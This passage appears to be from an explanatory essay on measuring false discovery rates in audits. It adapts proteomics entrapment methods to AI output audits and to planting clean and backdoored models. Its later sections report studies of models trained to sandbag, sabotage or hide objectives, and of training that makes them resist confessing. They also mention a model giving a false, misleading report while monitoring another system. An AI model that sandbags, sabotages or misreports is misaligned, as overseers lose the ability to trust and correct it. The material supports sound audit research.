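Suppose that in 30 of the 50 cases the audit flags only the planted output. In the other 20 it flags both the planted output and its partner, and the planted output scores higher in 4. The paired estimate is (50 + 30 + 8)/1,000, or 8.8%. The combined estimate in effect counts all 20 flagged partners as false, while the paired estimate counts only 8, because if all 20 were harmless, the planted outputs would be expected to score higher in about 10 cases instead of 4.

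### What the tests found in proteomics

Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published entrapment tests and considered only three valid. Eight of the others used the sample estimate, and four used the lower bound, mostly as evidence that a tool controlled its error rate. Two of the valid tests also used the lower bound, but with at least five planted sequences for each real one. At that ratio, the combined estimate is at most 20% higher than the lower bound, so the choice between them makes little difference.

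To test the estimators, the researchers used spectra from a known mixture of 18 proteins. The database they searched had 636 castor bean peptides for each peptide from the mixture. Every match to a castor peptide was wrong and almost every match to the 18 proteins was right, so they could count the errors directly. They then hid shuffled sequences in the database and averaged the results over 100 random sets. The combined and paired estimates closely matched the direct count, while the lower bound and the sample estimate were too low. This experiment resembles an audit for rare harms because hardly any of the candidates could be correct. In a database without the castor peptides, the combined estimate was too high to show that the software stayed within its limit, but the paired estimate was close to that limit.

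The researchers then tested working software. For data-dependent acquisition, in which the mass spectrometer selects particular peptides to break up, the paired estimates for four established programs were close to the rates the programs claimed. The results were worse for data-independent acquisition, in which the instrument breaks up many peptides at once and each spectrum is a mixture. The researchers ran DIA-NN and Spectronaut on ten datasets and EncyclopeDIA on four, all with a limit of 1%:

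| Program | Peptides: controlled | Inconclusive | Failed | Proteins: controlled | Inconclusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| EncyclopeDIA | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Spectronaut | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For proteins, 21 of the 24 tests failed. On one human dataset, the bounds for EncyclopeDIA were 6.7% and 9.1%. Both peptide failures came from single-cell data, where DIA-NN reported about 48% more findings than it would have at an estimated error rate of 1%. A program that exceeds its limit therefore looks better in any comparison by number of findings.

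These failures had gone largely unnoticed. All three valid tests in the survey covered data-dependent acquisition, and one benchmarking study had used a lower bound to conclude that DIA-NN controlled its error rate. The decoy method has a mathematical proof, but Wen and colleagues point out that many programs use variants that may not meet the proof's conditions. An AI audit can fail in the same way if its developers cite the proof without testing their own version of the method.

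### When planted items share the decoys' flaws

Madej and Lam, two proteomics researchers, object that testing shuffled decoys with shuffled entrapment sequences is circular. If real wrong matches score higher than shuffled sequences, both the audit and the test will underestimate the errors.

The same could happen in an audit of outputs. Suppose the audit flags 200 real outputs, 27 of them falsely, and generated harmless texts pass the threshold only a third as often as real harmless ones. The auditor plants as many generated texts as there are real outputs, and 9 of them pass, for a total of 209 flags. The decoys for the real outputs and for the planted texts contribute 9 wins each, so the audit estimates that about 18/209, or 9%, of its flags are false. In fact 36 of the 209 are false, or 17%, but the combined estimate is also 18/209, so the test seems to confirm the audit's figure.

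Wen and colleagues accept part of the objection but reply that the lower bound requires only that the planted items are true nulls, so a verdict of failure stands even if the items are unrealistic. They relied mainly on the lower bound for their conclusions about data-independent acquisition. They also repeated some tests with sequences from other species and found little difference. Those sequences are imperfect too, because some of the species may have contaminated the sample.

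An auditor can avoid much of the circularity by planting real outputs that people have read and found harmless. A few may still be harmful, but reviewers can reread the ones the audit flags (50 texts in the first example). The planted outputs should also resemble the outputs being audited. If they are all shorter or come from one old collection, the judge may score them differently, as it may with generated decoys.

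### How many to plant

Harmless outputs that people have checked are expensive, so an auditor may want to plant only a few. When harm is rare, planted items account for about r/(1 + r) of all false flags. The lower bound can therefore exceed the limit only if the true error rate is more than (1 + r)/r times the limit:

| Planted outputs per real output | True rate needed to fail a 5% limit |
|---|---|
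| 0.1 | 55% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 6% |

These figures don't account for chance, which matters most for short lists. If an audit with r = 1 produces 100 flags and none is planted, the expected number of planted flags could still be as high as 3 at 95% confidence. The combined estimate could then be as high as 6%, so even a list of 100 flags with none planted can't confirm a limit of 5%.

Planting many items for each real one makes the test more decisive, but it also lowers the prevalence, which makes the test less like the actual audit. With eight planted proteins for each real one, the lower bound on DIA-NN's error rate was almost 7%. Wen and colleagues caution that this shows only that the program doesn't reliably control its error rate in some conditions, not that the rate is that high in an ordinary search.

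### Clean models

Entrapment also requires that the audit be able to pick planted items by mistake. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate de novo sequencing of the modified proteome with OmniNovo*, tested their own program, OmniNovo, and an established one, MaxQuant, with up to 100 planted peptides for each real one. At a 1% limit, the estimate for MaxQuant rose from 1.49% with one planted peptide to 29.22% with 100, while OmniNovo's never exceeded 0.03%. But OmniNovo works out a sequence directly from the spectrum instead of choosing one from a database, so its wrong answers are unlikely to match a planted sequence. Its low estimate may therefore not mean that it makes few mistakes.

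An agent that writes its own hypotheses has no list of candidates either, but the auditor can hide a clean model, which has no hidden behaviour, among the models that the agent investigates. Any hidden behaviour that the agent reports in the clean model is a false discovery, so the false discovery proportion is 100% if it reports anything and zero if it reports nothing. An agent with a false discovery rate of at most 10% should therefore report nothing on at least 90% of clean models. If it reported something on five or more of 20 clean models, that would be evidence that its rate is above 10%, since an agent with a true rate of 10% has only about a 4% chance of doing so.

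Passing this test isn't sufficient, because an agent might become less careful after one real discovery and add several false findings to its report. A clean model would never trigger that mistake, since it contains nothing real to discover.

Two auditing studies give enough detail to count false flags on clean models. People made the final decisions in both, and each flag applied to a whole model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to find models that sandbag, or hide their abilities during tests. The team could train the models only in the second phase. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher at Anthropic used reports from an automated agent to look for models trained to sabotage the company's work.

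| Audit | Planted models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The results differ partly because of how the researchers built the models. Taylor and colleagues let an opposing team give the clean models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The three saboteur models in the Anthropic study did not conceal their sabotage, but the agent alone found only one of them. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most concerning scores.

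Both studies tested too few models to estimate an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge about their own. An auditor that flags neither of two clean models could still have a false positive rate as high as 78%. Planted models were also common in both studies, at two or three out of five. In an audit where saboteurs are rare, a larger share of flags would be wrong because of the base-rate effect. Neither study measures the false discovery rate of an agent that works alone and reports a list of behaviours.

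### What makes a model clean

A model is clean only with respect to particular behaviours. One of the two benign models in the study by Treutlein and colleagues gave a clearly false and misleading report when it was supposed to monitor another system. Flagging it for misleading reports would have been correct, even though flagging it for sabotage would have been false. *AuditBench* has the same problem because its models keep the quirks of the model they came from, and an agent may report one of those quirks instead of the planted behaviour. For open-ended reports, the auditor still has to check each claim with new queries.

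Labels are clearer when an audit tests for a fixed list of behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models, each with a different hidden behaviour, and tested every model for all five. Of the 25 combinations of model and behaviour, 5 were planted and the other 20 can serve as true nulls. Their method briefly trains a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour and measures how readily the model adopts it. With 5% of the parameters, four of the five models adopted their own behaviour, but not the other behaviours, almost as fully as with unrestricted training. The researchers compared learning curves and did not flag combinations by a fixed rule, but the same design could measure a false discovery rate if the threshold and parameter share were chosen in advance.

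They also paired each of the five models with a clean control and tried to elicit the hidden behaviour with ten prompt-only methods. A language model judged 100 answers per model for each method, and the behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the planted models and the controls. With equal numbers of each, about half the models that an audit flagged from these answers would be clean.

Controls need training similar to that of the planted models, or an auditor can tell them apart without finding the planted behaviour. A base model with no fine-tuning is a poor control if the auditor can inspect activations, because fine-tuning leaves traces. Taylor and colleagues therefore allowed harmless quirks in both kinds of model, and one clean model and one sandbagger had the same quirks. They also barred clean models from losing more than five percentage points on any test, since a real loss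 of ability could look like sandbagging.

### Planted behaviours and power

Researchers can use models with a known behaviour to measure the opposite error, failing to find something that is there. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early example, in which teams of researchers investigated a model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when another step combined the findings of many parallel runs. A second agent, built to search broadly for problems, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A third, which writes tests for a specified behaviour, distinguished models with and without it in 88% of runs. That figure combines misses with false alarms, so it doesn't give the share of flags that were wrong.

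*AuditBench* measures power on a larger scale, but it has no clean models. The agent makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any is right, so a successful run can include up to nine false claims. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool meant to make the target more honest lowered it to 22.3%, partly because the altered models' outputs often included false confessions of misalignment, which the agent then pursued.

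Power depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, trained on documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, trained on example conversations and then more thoroughly trained not to confess. Planted behaviours also vary in strength. Kane and colleagues chose the seven *AuditBench* models for their tests by how clearly each showed the intended behaviour compared with the original model. If the behaviour is barely present, an agent that reports nothing may be right, and counting this as a miss understates its power. Tests can also overstate power, because planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Narrow training may leave clearer traces than ordinary training in which a behaviour develops gradually.
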